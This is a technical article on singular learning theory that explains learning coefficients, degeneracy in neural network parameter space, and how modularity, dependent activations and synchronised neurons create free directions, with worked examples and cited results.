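# Modularity, Reuse and Sparse Interaction as Sources of Degeneracy in Neural Network Parameter Space

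## Background: degenerate parameters and the learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and many different parameter settings usually give the same function. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures how freely a solution's parameters can vary without changing the function, and relates this freedom to the probability that Bayesian learning arrives at that solution. The theory raises the question of whether networks made of weakly connected parts, or networks that use one part for several tasks, take up more of parameter space than other networks that perform equally well. If they do, Bayesian learning might favour one general-purpose planner with a replaceable goal over a large collection of narrow circuits.

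Proponents argue that weak connections leave parameters free to vary, and that a network needs only one set of parameters for a shared subroutine. Sceptics reply that sharing has its own drawbacks, that circuits in a network can overlap rather than separate, and that networks are trained by gradient descent, which is not Bayesian learning. Only some steps in the proponents' argument have been proved mathematically.

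### Parameters, loss and posterior weight

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly a network's outputs fit the data. If a network has N parameters, each setting of them is a point in an N-dimensional space, and the loss is the height above that point. A basin is a region around a solution in which the loss stays low. Degeneracy is the freedom to change the parameters with little or no change in the loss. A direction that allows this is called a free direction.

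Some free directions come from the architecture. Multiplying one layer by α and the next by 1/α leaves a network's output unchanged, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) illustrates. In a transformer's attention head, only the product of two of the weight matrices affects the output, so many pairs of matrices produce the same output. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives this as its first example. Such symmetries are present almost everywhere in parameter space, so they do little to distinguish one solution from another. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet instead finds the theory interesting because qualitatively different solutions have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy.

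A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which spreads probability over all parameter settings. After n data points it holds a posterior, in which the weight of a setting θ is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL(θ)), where L is the average loss per data point. With a uniform prior, two basins of equal depth therefore receive weight in proportion to their size. When the depths differ, the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of a region's weight, captures the tradeoff between lower loss and higher degeneracy. Loss differences much smaller than 1/n hardly affect e^(−nL), so the size ε of a negligible difference is of order 1/n. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) derive the same scale by considering a sender who transmits first a model and then the data encoded with it. They find that a grid of models finer than about 1/n draws distinctions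 that n data points cannot justify.

### How volume shrinks with the loss

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. For an analytic loss, Watanabe's theory gives its behaviour as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is a plain power of ε. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly and the solution is more degenerate. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify the low-loss region when an already small tolerance is halved. With λ = 4, halving ε cuts the volume by a factor of sixteen.

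The simplest case is a loss that rises quadratically in every direction. Along an axis with curvature h the loss is ½hw², which stays below ε as long as |w| is less than √(2ε/h). The low-loss region is an ellipsoid, each of its N axes has a length proportional to ε^(1/2), and the volume is proportional to ε^(N/2). So λ = N/2. Now suppose that N_free of the parameters have no effect on the loss. The region extends along those directions by a fixed length, whatever ε is, and only the other N − N_free directions shrink:

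λ = (N − N_free)/2

Murfet gives the example of a loss in ten variables that is a sum of eight squares. The other two variables do not affect the loss, so λ = 8/2 = 4. A free direction need not line up with any single parameter. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the loss (u + v)², where a change in u can cancel a change in v. The set where the loss is below ε is a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2 even though there are two parameters.

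Twice the learning coefficient, 2λ, is the effective parameter count, the number of parameters a solution behaves as if it used. In the cases just described, it equals N − N_free. The name also has a statistical justification. Watanabe showed that when many parameter settings give the same model, 2λ should replace the ordinary parameter count in the Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models.

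### Why flat directions of the Hessian are not enough

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, does not always determine λ. Its rank is the number of independent directions with quadratic curvature, and in the examples so far λ is half that rank. This relation fails for the loss L = w⁴. L is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. The second derivative is zero at w = 0, so counting only the Hessian's rank would miss w. But moving w away from zero still raises the loss, though more slowly at first than a quadratic would, and w counts as half an effective parameter.

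Zero-loss sets that cross themselves cause a different failure. The loss u²v² is zero on both axes, so it stays zero when we move from the origin along either axis, but not when we change u and v together. Within the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). This gives λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2, while the Hessian at the origin is zero.

| Loss near the minimum | Half the Hessian rank | λ |
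|---|---|---|
| Sum of eight squares, ten variables | 4 | 4 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 1/4 |
| u²v² | 0 | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | 0 | 1/4 |

Half the rank is thus only a lower bound on λ. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives an upper bound for networks with polynomial activations. Let d be the number of parameters left after removing the architecture's symmetries, and r the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes alter the function. If r = d at every setting that computes the target function, λ is exactly d/2. At a setting where r is less than d and no part of the architecture has become redundant, λ is at most (d + r)/4. This bound counts one half for each of the r directions and one quarter for each of the other d − r.

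Graziani also gives a two-weight network in which λ depends on the function learned, even though the architecture is fixed. The network computes b·aʳ·xʳ from an input x, for some fixed power r of at least 2. For any non-zero target, a and b can vary together along a curve without changing the output, and λ = 1/2. For the target that is zero everywhere, λ falls to 1/(2r). Any argument from degeneracy to modules or planners has to establish differences of this kind, either between functions or between ways of computing one function.

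### From the ideal case to trained networks

The definition above covers every minimum of the loss, whereas questions about internal structure concern one particular trained network. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the volume to a neighbourhood of a given solution. The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient, which depends somewhat on the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the coefficient, because the most degenerate minimum in a region determines the region's exponent.

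Bushnaq and colleagues, then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, list three further obstacles. First, two parameter settings with equal loss can compute different functions unless that loss is optimal. Second, a network whose training stopped early is often not at a minimum of the loss. Third, the limit ε → 0 captures only exact degeneracy, whereas ideally functions that differ only by noise would count as the same.

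For the first two obstacles they propose the behavioural loss, the average squared difference between a changed network's outputs and those of the original network with parameters θ*:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

The sum runs over the n training inputs x. This loss is zero at θ* by construction, so the original network is always at a minimum, and any parameter setting with zero behavioural loss gives the same outputs as the original network on all the training inputs. Matching outputs is a stricter requirement than matching training loss, and it gives an equal or higher learning coefficient. Two settings that agree on the training inputs may still behave differently on other inputs, which matters when drawing conclusions about behaviour in new situations.

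For the third obstacle they stop short of the limit and read off the exponent at a chosen resolution:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

This is the slope of log V against log ε, and the effective parameter count at resolution ε is twice that slope, computed with the behavioural loss. They consider the choice of ε an open question, but for several networks trained on one task from different random starts, they suggest using the variation between the networks as a guide.

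The one-parameter loss L(w) = b²w² + w⁴, with b much smaller than 1, shows how much the resolution can matter. The two terms are equal at w = b, where each is b⁴, so the crossover lies near ε = b⁴. Well above the crossover, the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ 1/4. Well below it, the quadratic term dominates, and b²w² < ε means |w| < ε^(1/2)/b, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/2)/b and λ(ε) ≈ 1/2. Both formulas give a volume of 2b at ε = b⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues, who introduced the example with c in place of b, print the crossover as c^(1/4) and the small-ε volume as 2ε^(1/2)/c², but the correct expressions are c⁴ and 2ε^(1/2)/c.

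With b = 0.1, the crossover is at ε = 10⁻⁴. The value of λ(ε) is 0.29 at ε = 10⁻³, which corresponds to about a thousand data points, and 0.495 at ε = 10⁻⁶, so the parameter's contribution nearly doubles as the amount of data grows.

Large networks seem to have crossovers at every scale. Ji and colleagues measured the curvature of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the open language model Pythia-1B. In a quadratic approximation, each direction adds close to one half to the effective parameter count if its curvature exceeds a threshold, and close to nothing if its curvature is far below it. The threshold falls as the resolution becomes finer. The measured curvatures had no gap between a large group and a negligible one, so the count kept rising over the whole range they examined instead of levelling off. An effective parameter count for a network like this therefore means little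 unless the resolution is stated.

### A lower exponent is not the same as a larger basin

The learning coefficient λ sets the exponent in the volume law but not the constant c. For a quadratic minimum with no free directions, c is proportional to one over the square root of the Hessian's determinant, so lower curvature enlarges the basin without changing λ. A minimum with a smaller λ is guaranteed to have a larger basin than one with a larger λ only as ε goes to zero.

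The quartic w⁴ has a lower exponent than the shallow quadratic 10⁻⁴w², 1/4 against 1/2, but at ε = 10⁻⁶ its low-loss interval is only about 0.063 long, while the quadratic's is 0.2. The intervals are equal at ε = 10⁻⁸, and the more degenerate quartic has the larger basin only when ε is smaller than that, which by the 1/n rule means more than about a hundred million data points. So even if modular networks have lower λ, they may not fill more of parameter space at the resolution of a real training run. Nor does finding a wider basin in an experiment establish that λ is lower.

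Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change the exponent, the local learning coefficient. But measuring a weight in different units rescales every volume, and so rescales the constant c. Comparing basin sizes therefore requires a stated prior, or at least stated units.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure V itself at a chosen threshold. The threshold limits how far the changed network's output distribution can depart from the original's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The raw volume is sometimes infinite. In a set of digit images, for instance, certain pixels are never lit, so the weights attached to them can grow without limit. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight the region by the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters.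 For Pythia-31M, a small relative of Pythia-1B, they estimate the chance of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one at about one in 10 to the power 360 million. This chance is difficult to estimate because simple sampling along random directions almost always misses the few directions in which the region extends furthest, giving answers that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often.

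### Exact values and estimates

Few learning coefficients are known exactly, because each new type of model tends to need its own algebraic geometry. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, lists the main exact results, most of them by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi. They cover reduced-rank regression, deep linear networks (several layers with no nonlinearity between them), and some three-layer networks, including ones with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Kurumadani adds upper bounds for three-layer networks with a wide class of smooth activations, at the singular points where an earlier formula does not apply. These bounds match the earlier exact results for networks with a single input, but can exceed the true value when there are two or more inputs. For models with just two parameters,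 *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the learning coefficient λ exactly from any polynomial with rational coefficients.

Everything larger calls for estimation. Lau and colleagues start from a trained solution w* and let the parameters wander under stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a procedure that combines small downhill steps with random noise, plus a pull back towards w*. They then compare the average loss along the walk with the loss at the start:

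λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The factor β flattens the posterior. The formula works because, once the walk reaches equilibrium, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the average scaled loss, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and each free direction adds nothing.

In deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, these estimates came close to the known values. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, gave five sampling methods a harder test, using solutions of differing degeneracy within the same network, with λ known for each. Every method could be accurate at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain Langevin sampling had an average error near zero, a substantial share of its runs diverged. It also underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions, while two methods that adapt the step size to each parameter overestimated it at less degenerate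 ones. Errors that vary with degeneracy can distort comparisons between modular and non-modular solutions. The adaptive methods were better at ranking solutions by λ, which is all most applications need. The standard convergence proofs for such samplers rely on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks, so theory does not yet explain why the estimates succeed.

Estimating the learning coefficient in the middle of training raises further problems. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that the baseline L(w*) loses its meaning away from a minimum, and that a slope with no curvature can make the estimate negative. Using the variance of the loss instead of its average removes the need for a baseline, but the variance also picks up noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. In one set of small image classifiers, this noise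 accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at a checkpoint midway through training, and it hid a later rise that appears in the corrected measure.

For large language models, there are no known true values of the learning coefficient to check estimates against. Urdshals and colleagues looked for indirect support in compression, reasoning that a more degenerate network should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. In Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the estimated coefficient rose almost linearly with the precision the weights needed (R² of 0.98) over a selected range of training checkpoints. This result supports the estimates' ordering of checkpoints more than their exact values. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true coefficients. Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. Under standard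 settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling the neighbourhood it was supposed to measure. When the pull was strong enough to keep the walk in that neighbourhood, the estimate reflected little except the prior.

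## How a network's internal structure creates free directions

Sampling gives a single number for a whole network and does not show which parts of the network create the free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues instead describe three kinds of internal structure that let weights vary without changing the outputs on the training data: linear dependence among a layer's activations, linear dependence among its backward Jacobians, and neurons that fire on the same inputs. They offer this list as a starting point and do not expect it to cover all the degeneracy in real networks.

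### The Hessian as a table of overlaps

The argument begins with the Hessian of the behavioural loss. Let f_k(x, θ) be the network's k-th output on input x. The derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter θ_a is

∂L_B/∂θ_a = (2/n) Σ_x Σ_k [f_k(x, θ) − f_k(x, θ*)] ∂f_k/∂θ_a

Differentiating again, with respect to θ_b, produces two sums. One contains products of two first derivatives. The other contains the bracket times a second derivative, and at θ = θ* the bracket is zero for every input, so this sum vanishes. What remains is

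H_ab = (2/n) Σ_x Σ_k (∂f_k/∂θ_a)(∂f_k/∂θ_b)

Each parameter can be described by a list of how strongly it affects every output on every training input. Each entry of H is, up to the factor 2/n, the inner product of two such lists, so H is a Gram matrix. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation and compares it with the ordinary training loss, where the bracket holds the network's prediction error. The extra sum therefore generally remains in that case unless the network fits its data perfectly.

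For a direction v in parameter space, vᵀHv is a sum of squares. Each square contains the rate at which one output on one training input changes along v, so the curvature along v is zero only if no training output changes to first order. Such a direction is flat but not necessarily free, as in the earlier example of the loss w⁴.

The rank of H cannot exceed the number of outputs measured across the dataset, so a network with more parameters than that has flat directions regardless of what it has learned. The widest digit classifier that Matveev and colleagues trained had 152,970 parameters, and they measured ten outputs on each of 10,000 images. Those outputs impose at most 100,000 independent constraints, which leaves at least 52,970 flat directions. Internal structure adds more flat directions when it lowers the rank below this limit.

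### Each gradient is a product

In a fully connected layer, unit i receives the preactivation p_i(x) = Σ_j W_ij a_j(x), where a_j is the activation of unit j in the layer before. (An extra unit with constant activation 1 supplies the bias.) A small change δ in W_ij changes p_i by δ·a_j(x), and each output changes by that amount times its sensitivity to p_i:

∂f_k/∂W_ij = (∂f_k/∂p_i) · a_j

The sensitivities ∂f_k/∂p_i make up the backward Jacobian, which depends on everything between this layer and the output, while the activation depends on everything between the input and this layer. The widely used KFAC approximation relies on the same split. It replaces a layer's curvature matrix with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the backpropagated gradients (*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, 2025). Linear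 dependence among either the activations or the sensitivities makes the weight gradients linearly dependent, and each such dependence is a flat direction.

### Linearly dependent activations

Suppose a fixed linear combination of a layer's activations is zero on every training input, so that Σ_j c_j a_j(x) = 0. Adding any multiple of c to the weights entering a unit in the next layer then leaves that unit's preactivation unchanged on those inputs. The multiple can differ for each receiving unit, so if the next layer has 100 units, one such dependence gives 100 free directions. If the first layer also has 100 units and its activations have rank 90, there are ten independent dependences, which give 1,000 free directions among the 10,000 outgoing weights. This lowers the effective parameter count by 1,000 and λ by 500. The weights can move any distance along any combination of these directions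 without changing the network's output on the training inputs, because the next layer's preactivations stay the same.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove a related result in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. If a hidden layer's activations stay within a lower-dimensional subspace for every input in the network's domain, more than one choice of weights for a neuron in the next layer gives the same function. A dependence that holds only on the training data is weaker, because a new input can break it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, reduces this problem. The component of the weights along c does not affect the training loss, so weight decay pushes it towards zero, and new variation along c then has no effect on the network's output.

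In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) studied networks trained on the MNIST digit images. The rank of the output gradients on the training images fell during training, while the highest rank attainable on any set of inputs stayed close to the number of parameters. Most of the extra freedom in those networks therefore existed only on the training data, and the parameter settings could have been distinguished by their outputs on other inputs.

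Activations in a real network are never exactly linearly dependent, so resolution matters here too. If a combination of activations has typical size s, changing its outgoing weight by δ adds on the order of s²δ² to the loss. At resolution ε, the weight can therefore move by about √ε/s. For example, at ε = 10⁻⁶, a combination smaller than 10⁻³ lets its weights move by 1 or more. Bushnaq and colleagues treat such a combination as absent and subtract one effective parameter for every unit that receives it.

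### Linearly dependent Jacobians

The backward factor can also be dependent. Suppose that Σ_i r_i ∂f_k/∂p_i = 0 for every output and every training input, so that changing the preactivations along r leaves every output unchanged to first order. Adding r_i s_j to each weight W_ij is then a flat direction for any choice of s, so each dependence gives 100 flat directions in a layer that receives 100 activations. If the activations have rank 90 out of 100 and the Jacobians rank 95 out of 100, the dependences give 1,000 and 500 flat directions, but 50 belong to both groups, so the total is 1,450.

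Jacobian dependence gives a weaker guarantee than activation dependence. Moving the weights along c doesn't change the preactivations, but moving them along r does, and the Jacobian describes only the response to very small changes. For example, if a network outputs p², where p = wx, then the Jacobian 2p is zero on every input at w = 0. The behavioural loss is still proportional to w⁴, so w counts as half an effective parameter rather than zero, as the previous section showed.

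Two directions can each be flat even though moving along both at once changes the loss. In the linear network f = v·u·x with u = v = 0, the hidden activation ux is zero, so v is flat. The Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden unit is v, which is also zero, so u is flat too. Subtracting both weights from the parameter count would give λ = 0, but the loss is proportional to u²v², the self-crossing case from the previous section, so λ is 1/2.

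For ReLU networks, these exceptions occupy no volume in parameter space. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, outside a negligible set, parameter space divides into open regions on which the rank of the output gradients is constant. They also prove that the pattern of active neurons almost always determines this rank. Where the rank is constant, the parameter settings that reproduce the training outputs form a smooth surface, and every flat direction is tangent to it. The exceptional points still matter because a trained network can lie near one, and its loss then looks, at a coarse resolution, like the loss at the exceptional point.

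In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) tries to distinguish true symmetries in trained networks from flat directions along which the loss eventually rises. The method measures how fast the curvature grows as the parameters move a distance t along a flat direction. If the loss rises as t^(2k), the curvature grows as t^(2k−2), and the direction taken alone contributes 1/(2k) to λ. Along a true symmetry, the curvature stays at zero. For a transformer block with one flat direction of finite k spread over many weights, the value expected from the architecture was k = 2 and the measured value was 1.95. A scan along a single weight gave 1.26. A symmetry whose path curves through parameter space can appear to have a finite k, so Shirodkar also checks the size of the curvature.

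The Hessian rank gives a lower bound on λ, and λ is at most half the difference between the dimension of parameter space and the dimension of the zero-loss set. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that λ equals this upper bound for deep linear networks, and warn that these networks therefore do not show the full extent of degeneracy possible elsewhere.

### Neurons that fire on the same inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons synchronised if their preactivations are positive on exactly the same training inputs. A block of synchronised neurons contributes W₂ r(x) W₁ a(x) to the next layer, where a(x) is the vector of activations entering the block, W₁ holds the weights into the block, W₂ holds the weights out of it, and r(x) is 1 when the neurons are active and 0 when they are not. Suppose we replace W₁ with CW₁ and W₂ with W₂C⁻¹, where C is an invertible matrix with no negative entries.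 The neurons stay active on the same training inputs, and because r(x) is a single number, C⁻¹ and C cancel, leaving the block's contribution unchanged on those inputs.

For a block of s neurons, C has s² entries, which give s² free directions. The s diagonal entries rescale one neuron at a time, as in the previous section, and every ReLU network allows these rescalings. The other entries mix different neurons, and they give free directions only because the neurons are synchronised.

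| Firing patterns of four ReLU neurons | Free directions | Beyond rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 4 | 0 |
| One synchronised pair | 6 | 2 |
| Two synchronised pairs | 8 | 4 |
| All the same | 16 | 12 |

These counts assume that the neurons' preactivations are linearly independent. If all four neurons fire together but their preactivations span only two dimensions, synchronisation adds 2² = 4 free directions instead of 16, because the dependent activations already account for the rest. A full-rank layer of 100 neurons that all fire together has 10,000 free directions, as many as it has incoming weights. The layer acts as a linear map that could merge with the next layer's linear map, and it adds nothing to the effective parameter count.

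Similarly, if two attention heads in a transformer layer attend to the same positions on all the training data and their value matrices have full rank, part of one head's computation can move to the other. For heads of dimension 64, this gives 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions beyond those the heads already have.

Grigsby and colleagues describe another mechanism that falls outside all three counts. When two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. One of the two factors in the product formula is then zero on each input, even if neither the activations nor the Jacobians are linearly dependent. KFAC would miss this freedom because it averages the two factors separately. Not every network has such extra freedom. Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, there is a region of parameter space with non-zero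 volume where the only symmetries are rescalings and reorderings of neurons. Their experiments on random networks suggest that networks without extra symmetries become rarer with depth and more common as width and input dimension grow together.

### Information loss and orthogonal features

Two online posts from 2022 had already linked the rank of this Hessian to a network's internal workings. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) counted dependences between training inputs instead of between weights, which gives the same rank. A network with N parameters, one output and k training inputs has k gradients, one for each input. If these gradients are linearly independent, the parameter settings that reproduce the network's outputs on those inputs form a surface of dimension N − k. The surface can have a higher dimension only if the gradients are dependent.

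Hebbar proposed that gradients on different inputs usually become linearly dependent when a network discards the information that distinguishes those inputs. Suppose m inputs produce identical activations at some layer. Their gradients are then the same for all later parameters and can differ only in the q earlier ones, so they span at most q + 1 dimensions. With 100 such inputs and 20 earlier parameters, at least 79 of the gradients are redundant. Hebbar writes that dependence is certain once m exceeds q, but m has to exceed q + 1. ReLUs strengthen the effect because an inactive neuron passes no gradient back to the weights before it.

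The post's early experiments gave little evidence that training favors such solutions. In networks with about 20 parameters trained on four data points, the dimension of the solution surface was a poor predictor of which solution training found. The more surplus parameters a network had, the less often training reached a solution with a reduced Hessian rank. Hebbar guessed that this happened because less flat basins had become more numerous.

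*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) interprets the Gram matrix differently, in terms of features. In its example, the network computes f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x. The gradient with respect to the parameters is the list of features 1, x and cos x, and the Hessian contains their inner products over the training inputs. If the only inputs are −1 and 1, cos x is about 0.54 on both, so it is a multiple of the constant feature. Raising θ₂ by 1 and lowering θ₀ by 0.54 then doesn't change the outputs, so the three parameters give only two independent features. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are orthogonal combinations of features, and larger features make the basin narrower. In the terms of the previous section, the number of independent features determines λ, while their size affects only the constant c in the volume law.

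In the comments on both posts, Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that the mathematics was standard calculus, true of almost any smooth function, and so was unlikely to yield surprising conclusions about deep learning. He also objected that behaviour can change while the loss stays the same, and that the simple Gram form requires squared error or something like it. He added that information loss might produce a low rank without a low rank implying information loss, and that a loose enough definition would make the two the same. Citing an example in which the output was linear in the parameters, he asked whether "feature" meant anything more than an entry of the Jacobian. Bushnaq answered that a feature is a function from the input to some combination of neuron activations, and that for small parameter changes the gradient approximates a deep network as one large linear layer.

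Hebbar later conceded that the post had not held up well. He no longer thought the exact claim was relevant to practical networks. He thought an approximate version, with a small determinant in place of a low rank, could be rescued, but doubted its value. The 2024 work of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Its behavioural loss directly measures changes in the network's behaviour on the training data, and its argument relies on facts about layers and ReLUs that do not hold for arbitrary smooth functions.

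### From degeneracy to absent interactions

Free directions rarely coincide with single weights. Matveev and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to imitate a teacher network with ten hidden neurons, then counted how many of the Hessian's steepest directions they needed to recover each network's performance to within a set tolerance. Up to the teacher's width, each extra neuron added 21 parameters and raised the count by 10.8, but beyond that width each one raised it by only 1.7. Three methods of deleting weights or neurons kept more and more parameters as the networks widened, so they missed much of this redundancy. Some of the gap arose because the methods deleted parts without adjusting the rest. When the researchers refitted the output layer after each deletion, the number of parameters kept by neuron removal levelled off too. At strict tolerances, however, the count of directions also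 kept rising with width.

Bushnaq and colleagues show that representing a network in different variables can turn some of this redundancy into missing connections. Their result applies to fully connected ReLU networks with exact dependences, and it does not cover Jacobian dependence. For each reduction in the effective parameter count that comes from dependent activations or synchronised neurons, beyond ordinary rescaling, the network has a representation in which at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers does not interact.

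The construction works through the network one layer at a time, starting at the input. If a layer's 100 activations have rank 90, ten of them are linear combinations of the other 90. We can therefore add the ten units' outgoing weights, suitably scaled, to those of the other 90 and then set the ten units' outgoing weights to zero, without changing any preactivation in the next layer. If the next layer has 100 units, this removes 1,000 connections, one for each free direction.

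A change of variables can remove interactions from a block of synchronised neurons. Suppose two neurons always fire together and compute p₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and p₂ = x₁ + x₂. The combinations p₁ − p₂ and 2p₂ − p₁ equal x₁ and x₂, so each new variable depends on one input and two of the four interactions disappear. In general, inverting a square block of the weight matrix gives the new variables and turns that block into the identity matrix. An invertible block of s neurons loses s² − s interactions, which is the number of free directions beyond rescaling. Bushnaq and colleagues write this step as if the change of variables could pass through the ReLU, but this fails when the change reverses a sign. On the input (−1, 3), both neurons fire, but the first new variable is −1, and a ReLU would set it to zero. The step works if the new variables keep the block's original switch r(x).

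When the dependences are exact, the result guarantees that at least a certain number of interactions are absent. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the construction too cumbersome when the dependences are only approximate. A later method, the Local Interaction Basis, is used for the same purpose in trained networks.

The inference from degeneracy to a sparser description does not hold in reverse. A layer that copies two independent inputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, has both cross-connections set to zero, so its wiring is as sparse as it can be without losing an input. But changing the weight from x₂ to y₁ from zero to t adds t² times the average of x₂² to the loss. All four weights count as effective parameters, just as they would in a dense, invertible layer of the same size. Because a weight of zero is not necessarily free to vary, an argument that modular networks have extra freedom must locate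 that freedom inside the modules rather than in the missing connections between them.

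## Weak coupling between modules

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that each module has some free directions, and ask whether these remain free when another module changes. If two modules do not interact, changing the parameters of one has no effect on the freedom of the other, so the network has at least as much freedom as the two modules have separately. If they do interact, moving along a free direction in one can remove a free direction in the other, and the total may be smaller. Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, so it should favour weakly coupled modules, all else equal.

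The step about separate modules is a theorem if the weights between the modules stay fixed. The step about interacting modules is weaker because it shows only that these modules may lose freedom.

### Free directions that interact

In a space of three parameters, the loss L = w₁² is zero whenever w₁ is zero, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃, so the zero-loss set is a plane. The two free directions, w₂ and w₃, are non-interacting because moving along one leaves the other free. Together they reduce the effective parameter count from the nominal three to one.

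The loss L = w₁²w₂², the self-crossing case from the earlier sections, also has two free directions at the origin, but they interact. At w₁ = 0.5, the loss is 0.25w₂², so w₂ is no longer free. The zero-loss set is a cross instead of a plane, and the effective parameter count is 1, so the two free directions together remove only one parameter. In an intermediate case such as w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is 1/4, they remove one and a half.

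Suppose two one-dimensional valleys intersect in a ten-dimensional parameter space. The simplest loss of this shape is a sum of eight squares plus u²v², and its effective parameter count is 9, the same as for a single valley. The crossing enlarges the low-loss volume only by a logarithmic factor. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which describes this example, instead puts the effective dimension at the crossing at 8, since the parameters can move in two directions there.

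Two rules give such values without a volume calculation. Suppose L₁ and L₂ depend on separate sets of parameters and have learning coefficients λ₁ and λ₂.

| Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| L₁ + L₂ | λ₁ + λ₂ |
| L₁ · L₂ | the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂ |

Lin (2010) proves both rules in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. For the sum, the factor e^(−n(L₁ + L₂)) splits into one part for each set of parameters, so the total posterior weight is a product of two integrals. Each integral shrinks like n^(−λ), up to logarithms, and the exponents add. The proof for the product uses the integral of L^(−z), which is finite for small z and diverges when z reaches λ. For L₁L₂ this integral also splits into two, so it diverges when z reaches the smaller coefficient. If the two coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add, which produces the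 logarithm for the cross. In the ten-dimensional example, the eight squares contribute 4 to λ and the product u²v² contributes 1/2, for a total of 9/2.

### Separate modules and a shared variable

Suppose a network consists of two modules. M₁ computes some of the outputs from one part of the input, and M₂ computes the remaining outputs from the other part. Each parameter is inside M₁, inside M₂, or connects the two. If the connecting weights are all fixed at zero, the behavioural loss is the sum of a loss for M₁ and a loss for M₂, and the sum rule applies. If M₁ has 60 parameters and 15 free directions, and M₂ has 40 parameters and 10 free directions, the network's effective parameter count is 45 + 30 = 75, and all 25 free directions remain.

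A connection can reduce this freedom, as a small example shows. Suppose M₁ computes an internal variable ax from an input x, and its own outputs do not depend on this variable. A connection with a fixed weight of 1 passes the variable to M₂, which multiplies it by b and outputs the result. Suppose also that a and b are both zero. Without the connection, a and b could take any value without changing the output, so they would add nothing to the effective parameter count. With it, the output is abx, the same two-weight product as in the previous section, and together they add one effective parameter. The connection therefore removes one degree of freedom, even though the network outputs zero with or without it.

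In general, M₂ may depend on m variables v₁, …, v_m that M₁ computes. A free direction in M₁ cannot interfere with M₂ if it leaves all of these variables unchanged. To count only such directions, Bushnaq and colleagues define a constrained loss for the parameters θ₁ of M₁:

L_C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ [vᵢ(θ₁, x) − vᵢ(θ₁*, x)]²

The first term measures changes in M₁'s own outputs, and the second measures changes in the variables that M₂ uses. Since the second term is never negative, any θ₁ with L_C below ε also has L₁ below ε, so the constraint cannot enlarge the low-loss volume. Therefore λ cannot fall, because a lower λ would make the constrained volume shrink more slowly than the unconstrained volume as ε decreases, and exceed it at some small ε. It can stay the same, for instance when M₁'s outputs already determine the shared variables.

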